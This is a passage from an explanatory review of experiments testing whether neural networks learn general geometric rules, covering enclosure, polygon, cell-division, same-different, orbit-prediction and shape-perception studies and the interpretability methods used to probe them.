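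Whether a dot lies inside a closed curve is a better test in this respect, because the answer depends on the whole curve. Baker and colleagues drew images with one closed, lumpy curve, 22 open pieces of similar curves and a red dot. Because an "inside" dot would rarely fall near the edges of the picture, they kept the "outside" dots away from the edges too, to make position alone a less useful cue. They drew 1,000 images of each kind and used 90% of them for training.

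The experiments started from two networks already trained on photographs, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50. Retraining only the last layer of AlexNet left its accuracy at chance (51%). Retraining every layer gave the results in the first row below. The other rows come from tests with 60 images each.

| Images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the training kind | 74% | 99.8% |
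| Curves with more bumps | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares and pieces of squares | 65% | 59.7% |
| Much larger curves | 57% | 60% |

Across the two networks, accuracy on the bumpier curves and the squares averaged about 66%. Guessing would often produce scores like 57% and 60% on 60 images. ResNet-50's result is more striking because it scored 99.8% on held-out images, which would normally be taken as proof that it had learned the task. Six people who saw 150 of the training images, with feedback but no explanation, did about as well on the new kinds of images as they had at the end of training.

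Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were judging how close the dot was to any piece of curve. The poor results on large curves fitted this idea, because a dot can be inside a large curve and still far from it. They then placed the dot at every possible position in a single image and mapped AlexNet's answers. When the image contained only the closed curve, AlexNet answered "inside" for nearly every position inside it, but also for most positions outside it, including three of the image's four corners. When they added the open pieces, the wrongly labelled regions had no clear relation to the nearby curves. The map was evidence against the idea that AlexNet was judging enclosure, but it didn't support the proximity explanation either, and what AlexNet was using remains unknown.

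The map covers only AlexNet, the weaker network. The evidence against ResNet-50 is its drops in accuracy, which show that whatever it learned didn't carry over to new curves. Baker and colleagues go further and suggest that convolutional networks lack the mechanisms for abstract relations. The enclosure experiment is weak evidence for that, because it used only 1,800 training images, each with a single yes-or-no label. Villalobos and colleagues trained their networks on 95,000 images with a label for every pixel, and some of the recurrent networks came close to learning a general method.

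In the polygon task, the right answers may have come from something close to a rival rule. Each image showed two regular polygons with different numbers of sides, one with a dot in its centre, and the network had to decide whether the dotted polygon had more sides. After full retraining on polygons with three to five sides, AlexNet reached 99.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 100%. On polygons with six, eight and ten sides, both fell to 50%, with AlexNet answering "more" every time.

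Baker and colleagues speculate that the networks used the angles of the corners, which are 60° in an equilateral triangle, 90° in a square and 108° in a regular pentagon. If a network had learned to answer "more" when a 108° corner was next to the dot, it might well have given the same answer for the wider corners of the test polygons, which range from 120° to 144°. That would fit AlexNet's behaviour. A network that compared the corners of the two polygons would have passed the test, because regular polygons with more sides always have wider corners. To distinguish that rule from counting, a researcher would need irregular polygons, such as a flat triangle with one 150° corner, shown next to a square.

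### Two rules that draw the same wall

In the cell-division study, Durrmeyer and colleagues made the "Errera" walls in the training data for cuboids and ellipsoids by cutting across the longest axis, which biologists call Hertwig's rule. A network that scored 100% on every cuboid and ellipsoid could therefore be following either Errera's rule or Hertwig's.

A third candidate is the centroid rule, the 2019 model, which picks the smallest wall through the cell's centre without requiring equal halves. Every flat wall through the centre of a cuboid or an ellipsoid gives equal halves, so this rule picks the same wall as the other two. Training on one family and testing on the other therefore can't distinguish the three rules. Testing on the superellipsoids suggested earlier wouldn't either, because the rules also agree on those.

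A triangle is enough to separate them. A right-angled triangle with two legs of length 1 has an area of 0.5, and its longest axis runs parallel to its longest side. The wall across that axis goes from the right-angled corner to the middle of the longest side. It is 0.707 long and divides the triangle in half.

A shorter wall cuts off one of the sharp corners. Suppose the corner has angle α and the wall meets both of its sides at a distance *p* from the corner. The piece cut off has area ½*p*² sin α, and the wall has length 2*p* sin(α/2). If the piece is half of the total area *A*, then

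length² = 2*A* tan(α/2).

With *A* = 0.5 and α = 45°, the length is 0.644. Its mirror image at the other sharp corner has the same length, and every other straight wall that halves the triangle is longer. (If the wall may curve, an arc around the corner is slightly shorter still, at 0.627.)

| Rule, with straight walls | Length of wall | Angle to the long-axis wall | Split of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
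| Across the longest axis | 0.707 | 0° | 50:50 |
| Errera's rule | 0.644 | 22.5° | 50:50 |
| Centroid rule | 0.615 | about 26° | 45:55 |

The long-axis wall and Errera's wall still agree on about 91% of the triangle's area. A network that followed the long-axis rule perfectly would therefore score 91% against Errera's walls, and could easily be mistaken for one that followed Errera's rule slightly inaccurately. The researcher should therefore compare each prediction with the walls of both rules and check its angle, since a tilt of 22.5° is much easier to recognise than a loss of 9 percentage points. If the network's walls are usually a few degrees off, one triangle might not show which rule it follows, but the average angle over many triangles would.

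The two mirror-image walls tie under Errera's rule in this triangle, so a network might blend them. Lengthening one leg to 1.2 breaks the tie. The shorter corner cut is then 0.659 long and the other 0.750, and the walls given by the two rules still differ by about 15°.

Giving the triangle some thickness makes it a 3D test shape. In a prism 0.5 thick, Errera's upright wall has an area of 0.32 and a horizontal wall through the middle has an area of 0.5, so the comparison between the rules also works in 3D. Durrmeyer and colleagues describe the cells in two regions of the embryo as triangular prisms, so such shapes also occur in nature.

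Their experiment with artificially divided embryo cells could in principle separate the rules, because they placed the dividing walls by minimising area (Errera's rule) instead of cutting across an axis. The network reproduced Errera's walls in most of the cells. But they compared its predictions only with Errera's walls, and where the two rules nearly agree, a correct prediction fits both. They could test the rules separately, without new training, by also scoring the same predictions against the long-axis wall in cells where the two walls differ clearly.

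### Choosing shapes on which the rules disagree

Shapes that separate two rules can be rare in an ordinary sample. *Decoupling the Roles of Cell Shape and Mechanical Stress* compares three ways of finding the long axis of a cell in a sheet of tissue, using its area, its perimeter or the points where three cells meet. The three axes usually point in nearly the same direction, so all of them predict the direction of division well. The researchers therefore looked for cells in which two of the axes differed by at least 15°. Among 600 cells, only 7 separated area from perimeter, while 58 separated the meeting points from area and 60 separated them from perimeter. In these last two groups, only the axis based on the meeting points predicted the direction of division better than chance.

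At these rates, a random test set of 50 cells would contain about five that separate the meeting points from area, and most likely none or one that separates area from perimeter. The remaining cells would raise every rule's score without helping to tell the rules apart.

Researchers who compare networks with human vision have the same problem. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes testing on images chosen because the candidate models disagree about them. One way to make such an image is to start from random noise and change it step by step until two models classify it differently. Fifty randomly chosen handwritten digits, by comparison, caused little or no disagreement. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) does this with six models of how different two faces look to people. One model was significantly better than all the others on pairs of faces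 chosen for disagreement, but none was on pairs chosen at random or pairs chosen to cover the possibilities systematically.

The search is simpler for division rules because a computer can calculate the wall each rule gives. A researcher could generate thousands of shapes, keep those where the two walls differ most, and discard any where a rule has two nearly equal best walls.

A shape on which two rules disagree as much as possible can still be a poor test if it is too unlike the training shapes. Suppose a rectangle 1.2 long and 1 wide has a thin slit 0.4 deep in the middle of each short end. Its longest axis still runs lengthwise, so the long-axis rule gives a crosswise wall of length 1. Errera's rule gives a lengthwise wall of length 0.4 that joins the tips of the slits. The walls are at right angles, and the two divisions agree on only 50% of the area. But none of the shapes used to train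 a network on cuboids had slits, so the network might fail here whichever rule it had learned.

It would help to add a matching control with the slits in the middle of the long sides, where both rules give the crosswise wall that joins them. If a network gets this control right, it can cope with slits, and its answer on the first shape is then evidence about the rule. If it gets both shapes wrong, the triangle is the better choice because it is a simpler shape, though the two rules disagree less on it.

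This search works only for rival rules that someone has written down. If there are none, a researcher can train several networks on the same data and search for shapes on which they disagree. When two models classify an image differently, at least one must be wrong, as *Controversial stimuli* notes. In cell division, though, two networks can disagree about an ambiguous shape and both be right, because the shape has more than one right wall. The researcher would have to check the areas of the two walls before counting the disagreement as an error.

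## What do pictures of predictions and the network's internals add?

Pictures of a network's mistakes can suggest rival rules that nobody has written down yet. In Durrmeyer and colleagues' study, the network that had learned the Anti-Hertwig rule on ellipsoids did badly on cuboids. For a brick lying flat, the pictures showed slanted walls that ran from two corners through the centre to the opposite two, where the correct wall was horizontal. Based on these pictures, they suggested that the network had learned to join the points of greatest curvature through the centre.

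This idea fits the training shapes, because an ellipsoid's surface bends most sharply at the two ends of its longest axis, and the correct wall passes through both. Nobody could have reached the idea from the accuracy score alone, because very different walls can get the same score. A wall that slants through the brick's thickness from one edge to the opposite edge scores 75%, whatever the brick's proportions, and so does a horizontal wall halfway between the centre and the top face.

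### What would confirm the corner-to-corner idea?

The same pictures also fit explanations that don't involve curvature. A cuboid's corners are both its sharpest points and the farthest from its centre, and the same is true of the ends of an ellipsoid's longest axis, so the network may have learned to use distance from the centre. It might also have learned to pick the largest flat wall through the centre. In an ellipsoid, that is always the correct Anti-Hertwig wall. In a brick measuring 3 by 2 by 1, the correct wall has an area of 6, but a wall running diagonally between two of the longest edges has an area of 6.7. A network that picked the largest wall would therefore cut cuboids from corner to corner.

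Choosing between these explanations requires shapes for which they predict different walls. Six different flat walls can divide a cuboid by passing through four of its corners, and the largest-wall rule allows only the two that contain the longest edges. Curvature and distance do not favour those two, because all eight corners are equally sharp and equally far from the centre. A researcher could therefore test the largest-wall rule by checking which corners the network's predicted walls pass through in many cuboids.

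Testing for curvature needs a different shape, such as an ellipsoid with a tiny sharp point added at each end of its shortest axis. Those points would be the sharpest on the surface but still closer to the centre than the ends of the longest axis. A network that joined the sharpest points would put its wall along the shortest axis, at right angles to the correct wall, and score about 50%. A network that relied on distance or area would put the wall almost where it was before. The sharp points might cause errors in a network trained on smooth ellipsoids, but such errors are unlikely to turn the wall by a right angle in shape after shape. If the wall did turn this way, that would be much better evidence that the network uses curvature than another picture of a slanted wall.

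### Choosing and rating the pictures

The corner-to-corner idea comes from a few pictures, which the researchers chose themselves. For the networks tested on new shapes from their own training family, Durrmeyer and colleagues show "representative" predictions but don't explain what made them representative. For a network trained on several types of embryo cell, they show the cell with the median accuracy for each type. This is more informative, because the reader knows that half the cells did at least as well. For the cell type they left out of training, they show the cells at the three quartiles of accuracy. That type has 33 cells, so about eight did worse than any cell shown, and a pattern of errors would be easiest to see in those eight.

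Choosing pictures by accuracy can also hide differences between errors, since the slanted wall and the misplaced horizontal wall both score 75%. A random sample avoids this problem but has to be fairly large. If an error affects one shape in ten, five random pictures would miss it 59% of the time.

The other difficulty is that the people who judge the pictures usually know the expected answer. When Durrmeyer and colleagues rated predictions for native cells by eye, they mentioned neither a second rater nor any attempt to keep the rater from knowing which cells were native. Many of their pictures also show the correct wall next to the predicted one, so a reader sees the answer before judging the prediction. A sounder protocol would go like this:

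1. Before looking at any predictions, decide how to select them. For example, take 30 shapes at random, plus the worst one and those at the 5th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of accuracy.
2. Draw every shape in the same style and from several fixed angles, because a slanted wall can look straight from one side. Leave out the correct wall and the accuracy score.
3. Mix the predictions of several networks with some correct walls and some deliberately wrong ones, and hide where each came from.
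4. Have at least two people sort the walls independently into categories written down beforehand, such as "straight across", "corner to corner", "ragged" and "other".
5. Publish all the ratings, along with the raters' agreement after a correction for chance.

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the share of pictures on which two raters agree, and *q* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category, then

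kappa = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If both raters call 80% of the walls correct, 10% partly correct and 10% wrong, they would agree on 66% by chance. An actual agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Once raters have confirmed a pattern, a program can usually measure it in every test shape. For the cuboids, it could record the distance from each wall to the nearest corners. The measurement would then not depend on selected pictures or a rater's judgment, though someone had to notice the pattern in a picture first.

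### A rule inside a small network

A picture of the final wall doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Intermediate outputs can show more, as they did for the recurrent networks whose marks spread inwards like colouring. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go further and try to work out the whole computation from a network's weights and internal activity.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed rise grokking.

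The task has nothing to do with shapes, but the trained network solves it with geometry:

1. It gives each number *a* a position on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the positions of the two inputs with the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines. This gives the position of *a* + *b*. A sum above 113 simply goes around the circle again.
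3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. It adds up the results for five different frequencies.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the runner-up, whose cosine is 0.998. The five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel one another elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they removed everything from the output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only added noise. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably. In the network's middle layer, ten directions of activity encoded the answer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing only those raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network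 would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

To see how far the network depended on the rule at different stages of training, they measured its loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed. This loss rose between roughly pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, so the network was relying more and more on the rule even for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss hardly changed during that time. It dropped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes the unneeded frequencies.

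A network with low test accuracy can therefore already contain most of a rule. But Nanda and colleagues had to know which five frequencies the finished network used before they could look for them earlier in training.

Tests on every pair had already shown that the finished network's answers were right. The internal account explains why they are right, since the identities hold for all angles and so allow no exceptions among the pairs. But the account covers only the 113 numbers for which the network has positions, and it may not apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task, though the paper proposes an abstract algorithm that they share.

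With cuboids, nobody can test every shape, so an explanation of this kind would be worth more.

### How a network compares two shapes

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied larger networks, called vision transformers, that judged whether two objects in a picture were the same. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and in each layer every patch takes in information from other patches. The amount it takes from each one is called attention. The researchers took transformers already trained on large collections of images and trained them further on 6,400 pictures of two small objects. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, and the right answer was "same" only if both shape and colour matched.

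In a transformer called CLIP, the early layers mostly moved information within each of the two objects in an image. Attention between the objects peaked at layer 6 of 12. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages, and they also found them in another transformer, DINOv2.

To find out what the network was comparing, the researchers changed the part of its internal activity that encoded colour separately from shape. In pictures where only the colours differed, they replaced both objects' colour codes with the same invented code. If the network compares colours in general, this should change its answer to "same". The change worked best when the invented code was the sum of two real ones and less well when it was a blend of two. It rarely worked with codes sampled to have similar statistics to the real ones, and never with random codes. The network had therefore learned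 more than a list of known objects, but its comparison didn't work on arbitrary codes.

In a harder task, the network saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from a network's activity, to tell whether one pair matched, and it was highly accurate from layer 5 onwards. They then used the probe to change the activity so that a matching pair would count as different. This reliably changed the network's answer at layer 5 but not in deeper layers, where the network no longer depended on the information in that form even though the probe could still read it. A successful probe alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe reads.

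The two stages did not reliably predict how widely a network generalises. CLIP and DINOv2 both scored above 99% on new pictures like those they were trained on. Lepori and colleagues then tested them on realistic scenes of 3D objects on a table, and both networks again showed the two stages. CLIP got 93.9% of the scenes right, but DINOv2 got 48%, no better than guessing.

The stages do seem to help, because training a network to develop them improved its accuracy. A transformer trained from scratch on a limited set of shape-colour combinations scored 76.5% on new pictures, and 93.9% with an added penalty that pushed its attention through the two stages. A penalty that separated colour from shape had a similar effect. On the task with two pairs, the network stayed at chance until Lepori and colleagues applied both penalties, which raised its accuracy to 94.1%. Its accuracy was still only 77.4%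 on combinations of shape and colour that it hadn't seen in training.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict almost perfectly without showing any sign of the rule that researchers expected. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. For systems it hadn't seen, it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.) The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

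*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues tested the trained network without examining its weights. They gave it a small amount of data for a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest, a method they call an inductive bias probe. If the network had organised what it learned around masses, positions and velocities, it should easily learn quantities that depend on them, such as force. But after further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly.

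Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer on the forces in 10,000 other systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems led to five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The researchers conclude that the transformer relied on a patchwork of heuristics.

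That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the force results, because predicting an orbit doesn't require calculating forces. Planets move in ellipses, as Kepler found long before Newton explained why, so a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that some transformers contain the information needed to do this.

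Liu and colleagues first identified a problem with the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the coordinates back from the learned codes, the R² was about 0.86, too low to compute distances well. They therefore used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With the best settings for each method, the network also predicted orbits more accurately this way than with bins.

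Then they varied how many past positions the network could use, and trained linear probes to read the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

The network with the more accurate predictions was closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's law of gravitation. Someone looking for Newton's law would have chosen the wrong network if they had picked the one with the best test score.

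*From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the work of Vafa and colleagues as evidence that models often fail to learn genuine mechanisms, and that this is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of interpreting them. But Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the failure Vafa and colleagues found depended heavily on the input format and on how much of the past the network could see.

However, Liu and colleagues read the networks' activity but didn't change it, so they haven't shown that either network uses the force or the ellipse to make its predictions. They speculate that a network that has learned Newton's law would cope better with situations unlike its training data. A comet moving too fast for the sun to capture would be a good test, because it obeys the same law of gravitation as a planet but follows a hyperbola. A network that computes forces should predict that the comet escapes,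 while one that continues ellipses should wrongly predict that it returns.

### When does internal evidence support a general claim?

Some findings about a network's internals only confirm what its predictions already showed. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a model trained on simulated orbits contains components whose frequencies follow Kepler's law relating a planet's period to the size of its orbit. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against orbit size, the law gives a slope of −1.5, and the fitted slope was −1.4991. But the simulated planets follow this law, so any network whose activity repeats at the same frequencies as their orbits would give nearly the same slope. The result shows that the model tracks the orbits, but not how it does so or whether it would work for orbits of a different kind.

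An orderly pattern in a network's activity may not come from training. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, studied how a network's activity changes as an object's hue moves around the colour circle. In trained networks, the activity traces a simple, regular loop. But on one measure of this regularity, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868, so much of the order came from the images and the network's design. Sun also compared ways of altering the activity to imitate a change of hue. On a common geometric measure, a random alteration could score higher than a correctly fitted one while ruining the network's later answers. A study of internal structure therefore needs an untrained network for comparison and a check that changing the structure has the expected effect on the output.

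Disorder inside a network is equally hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, like the one they found in the trained skull network. In a cell-division network, this might mean one procedure for long cuboids and another for flat ones. Such a network could be right on every test shape and still fail on an untested shape near the boundary between the two procedures. The skull networks can't show whether this happens, because their outputs match at every pixel. A disorderly network is a reason to test more shapes, particularly near such boundaries, but it isn't evidence of an error.

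Internal evidence supports a claim about untested shapes when it identifies a computation that the network relies on and that would work the same way for those shapes. Suppose a probe can read the direction of a cell's longest axis from the cell-division network. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same probe might work on an untrained network that passes the shape along. But if a researcher changes the network's activity so that the axis appears rotated by 20°, and the predicted wall also turns by 20°, the network is using the axis. The researcher could then predict that the network will place the wall across the longest axis in a triangular prism, where this rule disagrees with Errera's. If it does so in new prisms, the researcher has used internal evidence to find a rival rule that no test on cuboids could have exposed. If it doesn't, the network must also be using something else,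 and the finding about the axis holds only for the shapes the researcher studied when making it.

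## Does large-scale pretraining give networks rules that hold for new shapes?

Most of the networks described so far learned one task from shapes that researchers had made for it. Many current networks start with pretraining, in which a developer trains them on millions or billions of general images, often together with text. Users then train the network a little further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning, or simply ask it questions. Pretraining might give a network general geometric abilities that it couldn't learn from a few thousand shapes, but it might also leave the network with so many stored examples that hardly any test shape is really new.

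### Same or different?

In the late 2010s, convolutional networks seemed almost unable to judge whether two shapes are the same. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) first trained networks on 23 existing picture puzzles. The networks learned spatial relations, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, much better than they learned sameness. But the puzzles differed in their pictures as well as their rules, so the pictures could have caused the gap in performance.

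Ricci and colleagues made pictures that could be used for both a spatial task and a sameness task. Each showed small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. In the spatial task, the network had to classify the patterns as side by side or one above the other. In the sameness task, it had to detect whether at least two of them were identical. For each setting, they trained a network ten times from random starting weights, on 20 million images.

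The spatial task was easy in every run. In the sameness task, more than half of the runs never did better than chance once the images were over 60 pixels wide. Larger patterns did not hurt performance, even though there are 65,536 possible 4-by-4 patterns and over 500 trillion 7-by-7 ones. The networks therefore can't have been memorising individual patterns. Ricci and colleagues suspect that the networks learned filters that subtract one part of the image from another, with a separate filter for each relative position of the two patterns. For 4-by-4 patterns, the number of relative positions grows from about 1,400 in an image 30 pixels wide to about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. This explanation fits the failures, but it is still a guess about the networks' internals.

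The experiment measured how easily networks learned the task, so it didn't show whether a successful network could judge other kinds of shapes. It also covered only fairly small networks without pretraining. Even so, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other researchers cited this line of work as evidence for the broader claim that networks without feedback can't learn the relation at all.

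In 2022, Puebla and Bowers reported that deep convolutional networks could learn to judge sameness, but only for test images that resembled the training images at the pixel level. Even subtle differences could reduce accuracy to chance, and training on a wider range of images didn't prevent this. They tested new versions of the task with arrows, irregular polygons and other shapes. On a version made of lines, pretrained networks with 50 and 152 layers did no better than guessing.

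*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of pretraining for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. Some copies started from random weights, some had been trained to label photographs, and some came from CLIP, which had been trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The researchers fine-tuned each network on 6,400 pictures of object pairs and tested it on objects it hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

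They did this with four sets of objects: random closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. The table gives the CLIP transformer's median accuracy over five runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
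| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The plainest training objects gave the best transfer. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so a network has to compare their outlines, and this also works for photographs. A network fine-tuned on photographs can get by with comparing colours and textures, which doesn't help with squiggles. (Some of the scores near 50% exaggerate the failure. A network may rate identical pairs as more alike than different ones but draw the line between "same" and "different" in the wrong place. Tartaglini and colleagues found that this accounts for part of the effect, but not all of it.)

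The medians also don't show that one of the five CLIP transformers fine-tuned on squiggles did much worse than the rest on the other sets. The copies of BERT similarly differed in how well they handled unfamiliar sentences.

Pretraining clearly mattered, since neither design beat guessing on new squiggles without it. Before any fine-tuning, a simple formula applied to the output of the CLIP-pretrained transformer could separate same from different pairs with 80% to 100% accuracy. It's less clear which part of the pretraining was responsible. CLIP was trained on far more images than the other networks, and its captions may have included phrases such as "two of". Tartaglini and colleagues mention both possibilities but didn't test them separately.

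In these results, "same" always meant identical pixel by pixel, so a network could have compared small patches and ignored the objects. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned networks on realistic scenes of 3D objects on a table, in which two copies of an object differ in rotation and lighting. The CLIP transformers reached median accuracies of 80% to 90%, which comparing single pixels can't explain. No other combination of design and pretraining transferred consistently. Lepori and colleagues later traced separate perceptual and relational stages in CLIP transformers.

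Another test showed that the networks hadn't learned exact identity. The researchers made pairs that matched in some properties and differed in others, so the right answer was "different". The CLIP transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes answered "same" for 89% of the pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. The version fine-tuned on plain grey silhouettes did so for only 2%, but it answered "same" for 47% of the pairs that differed only in texture, which never varied in its fine-tuning data.

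Large-scale pretraining isn't the only way to get transfer, as Gupta, Rane and colleagues showed in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025). They trained small convolutional networks from scratch by meta-learning. Ordinary training improves a network's answers on the examples it has just processed. Meta-learning instead changes the starting weights so that the network does better on other examples after a little practice. Each round used one type of shape, with four to ten images for practice and three for the test. If θ stands for the starting weights, practice produces the weights

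φ = θ − α∇*L*(θ),

where *L* is the loss on the practice images, ∇*L* is its gradient and α sets the size of the step. The algorithm then adjusts θ so that φ does better on the three test images.

Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary training with meta-learning on the same data, roughly 100,000 images of ten types of shape. Ordinary training left the networks at chance on most types. With meta-learning, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on all ten. When the researchers left out one type at a time, accuracy on the missing type was about 95% for seven of the ten. It was lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, though still above chance.

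This is a strong result for such a small network, but the missing type may not have been entirely new to it. The method normally trains the network on a few labelled images before testing it, and it may have done so for the missing type as well.

Even a network built to compare objects can fail on new ones. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a twin network, made of two linked copies of AlexNet, to compare objects by two of three properties (colour, texture and shape) and ignore the third. On new colours, textures and shapes, its accuracy reached 62% when shape was the property to ignore and never exceeded 55% in the other conditions. People trained on 256 pairs scored about 80% on the new values, slightly better than at the end of their training.

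AlexNet is an old network trained only on labelled photographs, so this result doesn't contradict the success of the CLIP transformer. It does suggest that a comparative design isn't enough by itself. Together, the experiments since 2018 show that standard networks can learn a relation that carries over to very different shapes, but whether they do depends on the pretraining, the design, the fine-tuning shapes, the training method and sometimes the random seed.

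### Do networks share people's eye for regular shapes?

Another line of research compares the mistakes of networks with those of people. It began with an odd-one-out task that Sablé-Meyer and colleagues published in 2021. Each trial showed six quadrilaterals. Five were the same shape at different sizes and rotations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the odd one most easily among squares and did worse as the shapes lost right angles, parallel sides and symmetries. Neither baboons nor a convolutional network showed this pattern. A model that listed these properties for each shape predicted people's errors well, which some cognitive scientists took as evidence that people represent shapes with symbols that ordinary networks lack.

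Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*. They ran about 60,000 of the original trials on ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.2 million photographs, and on two transformers with far more pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2. None of these networks was trained on the task. Each network represents a shape as a list of numbers, so in each trial the researchers counted the shape whose numbers were farthest from the rest as the network's choice. Both transformers made more errors on less regular shapes, as people do, while ResNet-50's errors were more like the baboons'.

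Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2025), in *Which Neural Networks model human symbolic shape perception?*, compared many networks, some of them transformers and some not. They measured how different each pair of quadrilaterals was for each network, and correlated these differences with those inferred from people's speed and accuracy. All the networks trained on the smallest dataset resembled people only weakly. All but one of those trained on the largest dataset resembled people more closely than the list of geometric properties did. Whether a network was a transformer made little difference to how closely it resembled people. Large datasets usually go with large networks, so the effects of data and network size are hard to separate, although some fairly small networks trained on a moderately large dataset also came close to people.

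These results weaken the argument that a human-like pattern of errors requires built-in symbols, but they don't show that the networks use geometric rules. Rectangles such as windows, screens, tables and pages are extremely common in photographs, and a network might represent common shapes more precisely than rare ones. To separate regularity from familiarity, a researcher could train a network on pictures in which one lopsided quadrilateral is far more common than the square. If the network then found the odd one out more easily among the lopsided shapes than among squares, familiarity would be the better explanation.

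Campbell and colleagues also tested whether people and networks could learn a category from a few example drawings. The category was defined by how its lines and circles fitted together, and the wrong drawings contained the same parts in a different arrangement. People were right 91% of the time, compared with 70% for CLIP, 66% for DINOv2 and 64% for ResNet-50. The two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, shared people's sensitivity to regular shapes but were much worse at learning a new geometric construction.

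### Counting the sides of polygons

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so researchers can ask them about shapes without fine-tuning. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) asked 13 such models to name regular polygons with three to eight sides and to count their sides. Most were close to perfect on triangles and squares, and most failed on heptagons. GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, named 92% of the heptagons correctly but counted the sides correctly on only 58%. When models miscounted, they tended to answer six or eight. The language models inside these systems all answered correctly when asked in text alone how many sides a heptagon has.

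To find out whether the models could count sides at all, Rudman and colleagues drew shapes that were unlikely to have appeared in training. Some consisted of two regular polygons joined along a side. The shared side disappears from both outlines, so polygons with *s*₁ and *s*₂ sides give a shape with

*s*₁ + *s*₂ − 2

sides. Most models scored 0% on most of these shapes. GPT-4o counted 89% of arrows and 88% of plus signs correctly, but when the researchers put an arrow on top of a plus sign, all 13 models scored 0%.

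The formula is wrong for a regular hexagon joined to an equilateral triangle. Their angles of 120° and 60° form a straight line at each end of the shared side, so two pairs of sides merge and the outline has five sides instead of seven. Scoring by the formula would penalise a model for counting correctly. A triangle on a pentagon or a heptagon is also a poor test, because the outline bends by only about 12° or 9° at the join, and people might miss that too. But the models also did badly on a square joined to a heptagon, which has clear corners, so badly chosen shapes don't explain all of the failure. Eleven models scored 0% on that pair and the other two scored 10%.

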